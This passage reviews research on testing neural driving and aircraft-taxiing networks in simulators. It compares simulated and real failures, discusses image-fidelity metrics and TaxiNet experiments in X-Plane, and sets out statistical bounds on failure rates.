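| Inpainting with refinement | 36 | 92 | 2.6 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from the least realistic method, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic pictures may have misled the networks. The 31 baseline failures also came from fewer conditions. If those conditions were only the simulator's rain, snow and fog, with one drive per network, the baseline rate would be 2.6 failures per drive, the same as for the most realistic method. The baseline also included different times of day, so its true rate was probably lower, but the advantage of repainting is still much smaller than the totals suggest.

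Repainting clearly adds variety. The team identified 52 conditions, including deserts, coasts and a dozen cities, that would have taken a lot of work to model in Unity. They left out conditions that should change how a car drives, such as snow, because the simulator would still compute the grip of a dry road even if the image showed a snowy one.

They also tried the method in CARLA, a more detailed simulator of city traffic. There they tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with a laser scanner. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in the original scenes, but it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles in the repainted ones. For this test, the validator also compared the shapes of traffic lights, vehicles, signs and pedestrians. But a segmentation map labels which pixels are a traffic light without recording the light's colour, so a light that changed colour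 in the repainted picture could pass the check. Someone would have to look at the pictures to know how many of the 25 red-light failures were InterFuser's errors.

### Renderers without a hand-built scene

Neural simulators go further and learn the whole driving scene from recordings. Some, such as DriveGAN and GAIA-1, use a world model, a network that has learned how a scene develops. It generates a stream of camera pictures. UniSim instead reconstructs the scene from a single recorded drive so that the car can take a different path through it.

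Baresi and colleagues argue that such systems are useful for producing training data but unsuitable for testing a complete driving system. Recordings contain hardly any collisions or cars leaving the road, so a model that learned its physics from them has no good basis for simulating these events and may show crashes that would not occur. They made this argument in 2024 without testing it experimentally, and newer models may have learned more. The argument also applies less to reconstruction, because an engineer could generate the images from the reconstructed street and simulate the car with an ordinary physics engine.

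Physics matters less for single pictures, and a tester can do without a simulator. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to change one feature at a time in real photographs that a network handles correctly. They consider combinations of simulators and generators, such as DESIGNATE, too limited by the simulator's parameters. One of their rules is that a driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. Changing that vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures. Teal was not on the testers' list of colours but came from a vision-language model's answers to questions about the failed pictures. Adding a dust storm to photographs of Mars caused a network to fail to detect big rocks.

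The method assumes that each edit leaves the rule's conditions intact. This is reasonable for a change of colour, but less safe when an edit replaces the car in front with a truck, because the truck may appear to be more than 10 metres away.

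## Self-driving cars: whether simulated failures recur on real vehicles

A driving network processes many images a second, and its output for one image affects what the camera records next. An error on a single image therefore does not show whether the car would crash. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) distinguishes model-level testing, which checks a network's outputs on separate images, from system-level testing, which lets the network drive and checks where the car goes.

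### How steering errors build up during a drive

In an invented example, a car travels along a straight road at 10 metres per second and its camera takes 20 images a second, so the car moves half a metre between images. Its axles are 2.7 metres apart, and the lane leaves 0.85 metres free on each side of the car.

Suppose the network turns the wheels 20 degrees too far on one image. When the next image arrives, the car has shifted sideways by less than 2 centimetres. It also points almost four degrees off course, but the new image shows this and the network can steer back. Now suppose the network turns the wheels one degree too far on every image. The car follows a circle with a radius of about 155 metres and reaches the edge of the lane after 16 metres, or 1.6 seconds. A test that counts only errors above five degrees would report the harmless error and miss the one that takes the car out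 of its lane.

Testers can tell these two cases apart in closed-loop simulation, which DeepJanus used for its BeamNG roads, because each steering command changes the next image. Stocco and colleagues cite earlier simulation studies in which two networks with similar errors on separate images drove very differently, and tests on separate images gave more favourable results than simulated drives.

### A model car and its copy in Unity

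Stocco and colleagues compared simulated and physical drives of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car that steers by camera. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with four bends and no traffic. They rebuilt it in Unity from a high-resolution photograph and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's.

They used three network designs (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) and trained each design twice, once on 30 laps that a person had driven in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the real track. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The network tested in the simulator had the same design as the one in the car but had learned from simulated images. A carmaker needs a slightly different test, because it would put the car's own network into the simulator.

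The physical car does not record its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues used CycleGAN to make simulated images with known car positions look real, then trained another network to estimate the position from those images. That network's average error on images from the real car was 2.34 centimetres.

On these ordinary laps, the distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulator and the real track, but the distribution of the car's position did. The difference in position was large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch. The real car took a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often. A distribution of angles ignores their order, so two drives can have the same distribution and still follow different paths.

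To provoke failures, the team altered the camera images during the drive. They used 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and adversarial patterns, which are faint overlays computed to push the steering to one side. Each design drove one lap per setting in each environment, for a total of 642 laps. The table shows the combined results for the three designs.

| Change to the images | Laps in each environment | Stayed on track, simulated | Stayed on track, real |
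|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour strength | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Across the five kinds of corruption, the simulated car stayed on the track in 88 of 285 laps and the real car in 79. The totals are close, but the real car did much worse than the simulated one under changes in brightness, contrast and colour strength. It also failed more seriously, leaving the track without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation.

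The simulated and real results disagree more when compared lap by lap. Stocco and colleagues gave each lap a severity score from 0 to 15, depending on whether the car recovered and how early it left the track. The score was the same in both environments for 165 corruption settings, worse on the real car for 76 and worse in simulation for 44.

The car failed on the real track in 25 of the 86 settings (29%) that it had passed in simulation. Simulated failures were more reliable, as about nine in ten recurred on the track. The real car drove 79 clean laps under corruption, and 61 of these were in settings it had also passed in simulation, which leaves only about 18 for the 197 settings it had failed in simulation. These figures are approximate because the published tables disagree by a few laps. However, the real car failed in 72% of the corrupted laps overall, so many of the simulated failures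 would have recurred even with a poor simulator.

Adversarial patterns, by contrast, caused more failures in simulation than in reality. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the patterns, and conclude that developers can test this kind of attack in simulation alone. But only four adversarial settings passed in simulation, and although all four also passed on the real track, that is too few to show that developers can safely rely on a simulated pass.

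The study also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. It used Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty score that worked worst in the ORBIT experiments on Mars images. If engineers had repeated only the passes with uncertainty above the median, they would have skipped 44 of the 86 physical tests. Only 4 of those 44 had failed on the real track, compared with 21 of the 42 they would have repeated. The paper says this misses just 5% of failures, but it calculates that figure by dividing the 4 missed failures by all 86 tests. The method missed 16% of the 25 failures.

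### From 1,294 simulated cases to 23 track runs

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a full-size Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detected obstacles with a laser scanner rather than a camera, so the study provides little evidence about rendered images. But engineers could choose track tests for a camera-based system in the same way.

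In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The input model has three parameters: how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The safety rule requires the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, and the score is

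ρ = smallest distance during the drive − 2.5 metres

A negative score means the car broke the rule. A small positive score means it passed narrowly, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 random cases in the LGSVL simulator, using a 3D copy of a test site in Concord, California. About 2% of the cases broke the rule. The team picked seven cases to repeat at the real site with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. About eight people took half a day to set up and another half day to do around 25 runs.

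| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, surrounded by other passes | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and simulated passes held in 93.3%. These percentages are uncertain because there were so few runs. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true recurrence rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

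Repeated runs of the same case also differed widely. In one failing case, the smallest distance was 2.23 metres in simulation and 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres on the track. The 2.06-metre run ended in a collision with the dummy. Part of the variation may come from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy when a countdown ended. One track run is therefore not enough to decide whether a simulated failure is real.

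Fremont and colleagues took the actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times to separate errors in timing from errors in the simulator. They compared the trajectories using a distance measure that averages over the whole drive and combines metres and seconds. The simulated trajectories differed from the real ones by 0.9 to 1.4 on this scale, but from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. The simulator therefore still had errors after they corrected the timing. One likely cause is that it did not model the slight uphill slope accurately.

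They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo's planning seemed to be at fault, for example because the car switched between yielding and overtaking. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the run that ended in a collision involved a perception failure. Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which is long enough to affect the drive, unlike a single missed image. Testing the perception network on its own would probably have missed the other five problems.

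### What a simulated failure and a simulated pass tell an engineer

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) compared simulated and real results for the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. It counted false alarms, where a simulated failure did not recur on the real robot, and missed dangers, where the robot passed in simulation but failed in reality.

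Each of their tests places up to ten round patches of noise on the camera image without changing the scene itself, and the same patches stay in place throughout the drive. An evolutionary search looked for patches that change the robot's steering a lot while covering few pixels. It scored each set of patches on 51 varied images instead of one, and favoured parts of the image that strongly influenced the network's steering.

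From 600 sets of patches, the team chose 30 that made the robot leave the track in simulation and 30 that did not. They tested each set once on the physical robot and compared the result with two simulator runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the track in simulation | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Stayed on the track in simulation | 28 | 31 | 59 |

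Two common measures summarise this table:

- Precision is the share of simulated failures that recurred: 58 / (58 + 3) = 0.9508.
- Recall is the share of physical failures that the simulator had also shown: 58 / (58 + 28) = 0.6744.

The physical robot failed in 95% of comparisons where the simulator showed a failure, but passed in only 53% of those where the simulator showed a pass. Simulated failures therefore predicted the robot's behavior much more reliably than simulated passes did.

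The paper describes the 28 missed failures as 28 perturbations, but they are comparisons, so a set of patches that passed both simulator runs counts twice. The other published counts are consistent with 16 different sets, of which 12 passed both runs and 4 passed one.

Flaws in the simulation may not explain all of them. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, whereas the physical track was U-shaped with tighter turns, which leave less room to recover from a mistake. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the patches would work on more than one track, so recall reflects the harder track as well as any flaws in the simulation.

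Recall also depends on how the team picked the tests. In a typical search, 70% of the patches caused a failure in simulation, but only half of the 60 sets chosen for the robot had caused one. If the sample had contained 70% simulated failures, with everything else unchanged, recall would have been about 0.82.

Fremont and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with passes that held more often than failures recurred. Their samples were small, but the two results can both be right because these rates depend on how common real failures are. Suppose a simulator detects 67% of dangerous conditions and raises a false alarm for 9% of safe ones, roughly as in the robot study. An engineer tests 10,000 conditions, of which 200 (2%) are really dangerous:

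| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator shows a failure | 134 | 882 |
| Simulator shows a pass | 66 | 8,918 |

Now only 13% of the simulated failures recur on the real vehicle, compared with more than 99% of the simulated passes. The simulator is the same, and the percentages favour passes only because danger is rare.

The two kinds of error still have different consequences. The 882 false alarms take up time on the test track, where engineers can recreate the exact conditions of each simulated failure and would find that the car handles them safely. The 66 missed dangers are among 8,984 passes that nobody has a particular reason to check, with no indication of which ones to look at, and they may first be discovered on the road.

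Engineers therefore also need to repeat a random sample of the simulated passes on the real vehicle. If the vehicle passes all of 60 such tests, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the simulated passes are wrong. That error rate may still be too high for a car, and confirming a much lower limit would take far more physical tests.

### Measuring fidelity for one network

Physical drives are expensive, so researchers also compare how a network responds to matching real and simulated images. The result applies only to that network, since another may respond to different details. For a photograph x_r and a simulated image x_s of the same scene, Cheng and colleagues' output fidelity requires the difference D between the network's outputs to be at most ε, or D(f(x_r), f(x_s)) ≤ ε. Latent-feature fidelity sets the same kind of limit for fˡ, the values in each chosen inner layer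 l. Safety-aware fidelity requires S(f(x_r)) = S(f(x_s)), where S keeps only the outputs on which safety depends.

For a steering network, Safaei and colleagues turn the difference between the two steering values into an agreement score:

exp(−|θ_r − θ_s| / 0.2)

The score is 1 if the values are equal, 0.61 if they differ by 0.1 and 0.37 if they differ by 0.2. For a classifier, a tester could compare the confidences it gives each label.

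Cheng and colleagues point out that similar values in the inner layers do not guarantee similar outputs, because the remaining layers can magnify a small difference. Safety-aware fidelity depends on a person deciding correctly which outputs matter. For example, a car 100 metres ahead may be irrelevant in a car park but important on a motorway.

The original definitions are also too weak because they accept a simulated image if it agrees with at least one real image that matches the scene description. Thousands of photographs could match "car in front, rain", and the network may miss the car in one of them because of an odd reflection. A simulated image in which the network misses the car would then count as faithful, even if the network finds the car in every other photograph. Comparing fixed pairs, as in the formulas above, avoids this problem but requires a closely matching real image for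 every simulated one.

Cheng and colleagues tested safety-aware fidelity on 90 driving photographs from KITTI and three sets of synthetic counterparts. One set came from the CARLA driving simulator with style transfer, and the other two came from a diffusion model guided by the edges or the depth in each photograph. They ran three object detectors and counted the large, and so presumably nearby, objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair. They also tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness adjustments on the synthetic images, and the table gives the lowest and highest counts across these.

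| Detector | CARLA with style transfer | Diffusion from edges | Diffusion from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

For FCOS, images from CARLA were about twice as consistent as those made from edges, but for SSD300 the two were almost equal. A tester who chose a simulator based on one detector's results could therefore misjudge how well it suits another detector. Adjusting the images helped much less than choosing a better generator. In six of the nine combinations of detector and generator, the best settings for safety-aware fidelity differed from the best settings for output fidelity, which also counts small objects.

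The counts combine two errors that matter differently in testing. If the detector misses a car in the photograph but finds it in the synthetic image, simulated testing would miss a dangerous failure. The reverse is a false alarm. Two generators with 105 inconsistencies each could therefore differ greatly in how safe they are to rely on, so reporting the two errors separately would be better. Cheng and colleagues also chose the best settings on the same 90 pairs they used for the counts, so the improvement may be smaller on new images.

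### Equal outputs from different evidence

Output comparisons cannot detect a network that gives the same answer for different reasons, which is why Safaei and colleagues compare maps of the influential pixels. In their 2026 benchmark, the calculation for a steering network works as follows:

1. Software gradually alters the image until the steering value shifts by about 0.1, while keeping the alteration as small as possible.
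2. It records how much each pixel changed. This gives a map M(x) with high values where small changes had a strong effect on the steering.
3. It averages the map over the n cells of a coarse grid, and does the same for the other image.
4. It compares the two maps cell by cell.

The result is called decisive-feature fidelity (DFF). Despite the name, a lower value means a better match:

DFF = (1/n) Σ (M(x_r)ₚ − M(x_s)ₚ)²

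where p runs over the cells.

The following invented pair uses a grid of only four cells, each covering one kind of object. The network returns a steering value of 0.10 for the photograph and 0.11 for the simulated image, so the agreement score is exp(−0.01 / 0.2) = 0.95.

| Cell | Map for the photograph | Map for the simulated image | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0049 |
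| Road surface | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Sky | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Building | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The sum is 0.0114, so DFF is 0.0114 / 4 = 0.00285. If the simulated map had been 0.07 for the lane line, 0.02 for the road, 0.01 for the sky and 0 for the building, DFF would have been only 0.00005.

This difference would matter when an engineer tested the network with worn lane markings. In the simulator, the network relies on the sky, perhaps on a regular pattern in the rendered clouds, so fading the line would hardly affect the steering and the network would pass. On a real road, it relies on the line and could drift out of its lane. Comparing the outputs for the original pair of images would not have revealed the problem, because they were nearly identical.

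DFF measures the size of the mismatch but doesn't identify its cause. Another measure, C-DFF, uses a segmentation network to assign each cell to a kind of object and averages the map over each kind. In this example, the simulated image's average minus the photograph's is −0.07 for the lane line and +0.08 for the sky, so the engineer knows to examine those two areas.

The benchmark combines 96 pairs, ten image generators and three networks to give 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of them, the images looked alike and the outputs agreed relatively well, but the maps differed relatively strongly. These judgments are relative to the other comparisons in the benchmark, so the 426 cases are worth inspecting more closely but are not proven faults. None of the experiments checked whether a large DFF predicts a wrong test result, such as a network that passes a simulated test with worn markings but fails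 on the road.

DFF results also need caution. One of the ten generators produced badly distorted scenes, yet it had the best average C-DFF for the lane-line network. When Safaei and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different method of finding the influential pixels, the two methods ranked the generators inconsistently for steering and lane lines. They do report that DFF detected a dependence they had deliberately built into a test case, while output agreement did not. DFF can therefore reveal a mismatch that other measures do not detect, but it is not yet a reliable way to choose between simulators.

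### Shadows that look like lane markings

People can also rate how realistic a simulated image looks, which requires no access to the network. But their impression of the whole scene may have little to do with the details that affect a network. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LanEvil++, a set of lane-detection tests with 94 scenes created in CARLA. The scenes contain 14 kinds of misleading details, including tyre marks, repaired cracks, reflections and shadows. For instance, sunlight shining through a railing can leave bright strips on the road that look like lane lines.

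The team chose these features by consulting American and British crash records, which list shadows and dazzling reflections among the causes of accidents. They also considered how often each feature appears in driving photographs and how often it causes errors in OpenPilot, an open-source driving system.

The misleading features lowered the accuracy of lane detectors by 5.27% on average, and shadows had the largest effect, at 7.20%. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 10.49%. These figures compare clean and altered scenes in the same simulator, so a rendering flaw that affects both equally should have little effect on them. A flaw in the feature itself is more serious. If CARLA draws shadow edges too sharply, the detectors may mistake them for lane lines more often than they would on a real road.

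People might not notice those sharp edges, and could rate the simulated images almost as highly as photographs because the road, the cars and the light look natural. They might also mark an image down for artificial-looking trees, which may not affect a lane detector at all. Even nearly equal ratings would not show that a detector makes the same errors on both kinds of image. Similarly, most of the image-quality measures that Lambertenghi and Stocco examined predicted a network's errors poorly.

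Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenPilot and LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, in altered simulated scenes. The misleading features caused perception errors, at least some of which led to wrong decisions and accidents. The team also found safety-critical failures in real traffic scenes, but as individual case studies rather than matched pairs. These cases confirm that the danger exists outside the simulator, but they do not show how often a particular simulated failure would recur there.

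## Aircraft taxiing: testing a runway-tracking network in a flight simulator

Shadows also caused errors in TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed to keep a taxiing aircraft on a runway's centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested it in X-Plane, a flight simulator that renders the camera images and computes how the aircraft moves.

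TaxiNet takes an image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates two numbers. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. TaxiNet is therefore a regression network, which returns measurements, and not a classifier. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a later study of the same task, gives a controller of this kind:

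φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the cross-track error in metres, θ the heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a steering angle of −8.1 degrees, which turns it back. If the network's estimate of the offset is wrong by 2 metres, the steering angle changes by about 1.5 degrees.

Boeing gave the network to the testers, most of them at Berkeley, without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they had to find the gaps in its training themselves. After the first round of experiments, Boeing disclosed the training settings. The Berkeley team then trained its own version of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments. The results were similar, and the published numbers come from this version.

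### A runway written as a program

The input model is a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. (The pedestrian scenario that a full-size car repeated on a test track was also a Scenic program.) In paraphrase, the program for the runway reads:

```
time of day = anywhere from 06:00 to 18:00

with probability 2/3:
    rain   = none
    clouds = any of the 6 types
otherwise:
    rain   = anywhere from 25% to 100%
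    clouds = any type that can bring rain

aircraft:
    offset from centreline    = up to 8 m left or right
    distance along the runway = 0 to 2,000 m
    heading                   = up to 30° off the centreline
```

All values within a range are equally likely. Rain starts at 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw none below about that value. To keep the test fair, the team chose ranges for the starting position that always let the aircraft reach the centreline within ten seconds.

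VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, runs the same kind of loop as in the van example, except that each test is 30 seconds of taxiing in X-Plane with TaxiNet steering. VerifAI stores each score in a table with the values that produced it. The next values can come from a random sampler or from an optimising sampler, which uses the earlier scores.

### From distance to a score

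Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues wrote this in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about when something must be true:

□ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the cross-track error, and □ means "at every moment". A run that starts 8 metres off the centreline would break this rule immediately, so for such runs they used a weaker one:

◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

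◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the first ten seconds". The aircraft must be within 1.5 metres of the centreline by the ten-second mark and stay there for the rest of the run.

VerifAI turns the rule into a number called robustness, ρ, which is negative if the run breaks the rule, like the score in the pedestrian test. For a 30-second run, the weaker rule gives

ρ = 1.5 − (greatest distance from the centreline between 10 and 30 seconds)

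If the aircraft's maximum deviation in that period is 0.9 metres, ρ is 0.6. If it is 4 metres, ρ is −2.5. A search for failures minimises ρ.

### Four thousand runs and their causes

In the main experiment, failures were so common that the team didn't need an optimiser. Of more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, 44.8% broke the weaker rule, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. A third of the runs had rain, and many began far from the centreline or at a steep angle to it, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing.

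To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted ρ against each parameter. The worst results came from runs that started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, where ρ fell to about −30, meaning the aircraft was more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

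TaxiNet's performance also depended on the time of day. It nearly always succeeded in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, which the team attributed to dim light. The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Too much light could not explain the worse results under a clear afternoon sky, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time.

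The testers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Because clouds made the shadow much fainter, they ran a new series of tests under a clear sky, changing only the time of day, and then repeated it with X-Plane's shadows switched off. In the repeat, the strong afternoon fluctuations in ρ disappeared. This is better evidence of a cause than the early-morning result, because the two series differed only in the shadows, which can't be switched off at a real airport.

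The team also used the simulator to separate the network's errors from the controller's. They repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the true offset and heading instead of TaxiNet's estimates. Every run then satisfied the rule, so all the failures came from the network. In the test-track study of Apollo, by contrast, planning seemed to be at fault in most of the unsafe runs.

### Retraining with images from the program

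The same Scenic program can supply training images. Fremont and colleagues took one image from each of many sampled scenes, built a new training set of the original size and trained a new network from scratch. For a second version, they chose the scenes with a Halton sampler, which spreads values more evenly than random draws. In a third version, images of the start of the runway and the area around the crossing made up 50% of the set, up from 20%.

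They also tried training the first new network further, with 20% more images. The table gives the percentage of test runs with each result.

| Training images | Satisfied the rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2 | 9.1 |
| New set, random scenes | 82 | 3.9 |
| New set, evenly spread scenes | 83 | 0.6 |
| New set, more of the crossing and runway start | 86 | 0.5 |
| Random scenes, plus 20% more of the same | 85 | not given |
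| Random scenes, plus 20% from learned failure conditions | 82 | not given |
| Random scenes, plus 20% from the crossing | 73 | not given |

The large improvement in the second row came from the choice of training scenes, since the size of the training set and the training settings stayed the same. The same program generated the new network's training data and its tests, both on the same runway, so the 82% measures how well the network handles the conditions it was trained for, and another runway would be a harder test.

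Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but not the problem at the crossing. Even the network trained on extra images of the crossing usually strayed several metres there, although it rarely left the runway. It also did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway.

The "learned failure conditions" came from a cross-entropy sampler, which repeatedly makes values with low scores more likely. After about 1,200 runs with the first new network, it placed the starting position between 1,400 and 1,600 metres about 79% of the time, compared with 10% in the original program, so it had found the crossing without help. Although the sampler was good at finding failures, it was a poor source of training data. Adding images from these conditions improved the network less than adding ordinary ones, and adding only crossing images made it worse. Perhaps images with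 hidden markings contain little information about the aircraft's position.

Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was never meant for deployment. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, instead expects errors and limits their consequences. He deliberately ran a network trained only on morning images at 4 pm. Separate monitors based on GPS, inertial sensors and conventional line detection estimated the aircraft's position and could command it to slow down or stop.

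### Lighting and a much smaller network

Many later studies of the taxiing task use a simpler network and a public set of X-Plane 11 images. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reuses both for a hypothetical landing system. According to the paper, the network's creators cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each image, converted the rest to greyscale at 128 by 256 pixels and divided it into 128 squares. They then averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square to produce one pixel of an 8-by-16 image.

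Bright paint remains visible after this process, but a dark shadow covering only part of a square can disappear. The small network may therefore fail under different conditions from Boeing's original, so results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

The creators trained a separate network for each of four lighting conditions and another on all the images. The table shows the combined squared error in offset and heading on test images.

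| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Networks trained on daylight images did badly at night, and vice versa. The network trained on all conditions did better at night than the one trained only on night images, but it had four times as many training images, so variety may not be the only reason. Paul and colleagues report errors on separate images, not how far the aircraft would have strayed.

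### Searching an autoencoder instead of the weather

In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) planned to test a version of TaxiNet without a simulator in the loop. They turned it into a classifier with five classes: far left, left, centre, right and far right. The decoder of a conditional VAE was to generate the test images from the desired label and a latent vector of 32 numbers.

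The search scores each latent vector on how uncertain the network under test is about the resulting image and how close the vector is to the middle of the latent space, where the training images are concentrated. This assumes that the decoder produces images that match the requested label and that ordinary-looking images lie near the middle. As with other latent-space methods, the tester cannot specify conditions such as 3 pm or a shadow, and the results depend on what the training images contain.

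The paper lists TaxiNet among its four tasks but reports no failures for it, because the decoder could not reliably produce realistic runway images. The available results cover handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each method ran until it had found 1,000 errors, and people then discarded the images that were invalid or had the wrong label.

| | Digits, search | Digits, random | Clothing, search | Clothing, random |
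|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Usable errors out of 1,000 | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |

Random sampling was faster than the search and produced more usable tests. For digits, the search needed 90 times fewer images, but measuring the network's uncertainty took longer than generating the extra images. Byun and colleagues conclude that random sampling was better, at least with their scoring function. That conclusion depends on how long each test takes. A decoder draws a digit in about a millisecond, while each TaxiNet run covers 30 seconds of taxiing, so in a flight simulator a search that needs far fewer tests could easily save time overall.

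### Bounding the probability of failure

A random sample of simulator runs can also support a statement about runs that nobody has simulated. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a distribution measured from N independent runs is likely to be from the true one. To be within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most β of being wrong, a tester needs

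N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, N is 381. For the earlier study's 4,000 random runs and the same β, the formula gives an ε of about 0.031, so the true share of runs in which TaxiNet satisfied the rule lies between about 52% and 58%. This range accounts only for random sampling error and takes the Scenic program's distribution and X-Plane's images as given.

*SAVER* tests the small network in one situation. The simulated aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline, points 10 degrees away from it and taxis for 100 metres. Random noise with a variance of 50 changes every pixel of the shrunken image. The aircraft should end within 1 metre of the centreline with a probability of at least 90%.

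After 381 runs, which took two hours, it did not meet this requirement. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues then calculated how much wider the limit would have to be. The inequality gave an extra 0.9 metres, for a limit of 1.9 metres. Another method, scenario optimisation, gave an extra 1.25 metres, for a limit of 2.25 metres.

The 1.9-metre limit is the distance within which 90% of the simulated runs ended. Since that percentage can be off by ten points, the inequality guarantees a true probability of only 80%. Scenario optimisation, which requires at least 126 runs, sets the limit at the largest deviation in the sample, 2.25 metres. The chance that the largest of 126 independent deviations is too small to cover 90% of all runs is 0.9¹²⁶, or about two in a million, so the 2.25-metre limit does support the 90% claim.

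Both limits apply only to this starting position and this kind of noise. Independent noise in each pixel resembles the noise from a poor sensor more than it resembles a shadow, which darkens a whole area and stays there from one image to the next. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report no runs without noise, so it is unclear how much of the deviation the noise caused.

### Models that replace the images

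The 2021 study with the steering formula replaced X-Plane with a generative network trained on X-Plane's images. Verification software can then analyse the generator and TaxiNet together, covering every image the generator can produce instead of a sample. Such a proof would apply to a real runway only if the generator could produce every image the camera might take.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the camera and the network together and calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches an error state. It groups the network's estimates into classes to keep the calculation manageable. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives possible boundaries: five classes for offsets of up to 8 metres and three for headings of up to 35 degrees. The middle offset class runs from −1.6 to 1.6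 metres, close to Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres. A tiny error at a boundary can change the class, as with the eight gaze classes, but an error of 3 metres may not. A model that draws each error independently would underestimate the danger of a crossing or a shadow, which can cause many similar errors in a row.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes almost nothing about the images. It allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and analyzes only the controller and the aircraft's movement. This avoids the question of whether simulated images are realistic, but someone still has to show that the network's errors stay within what the rest of the system can tolerate.

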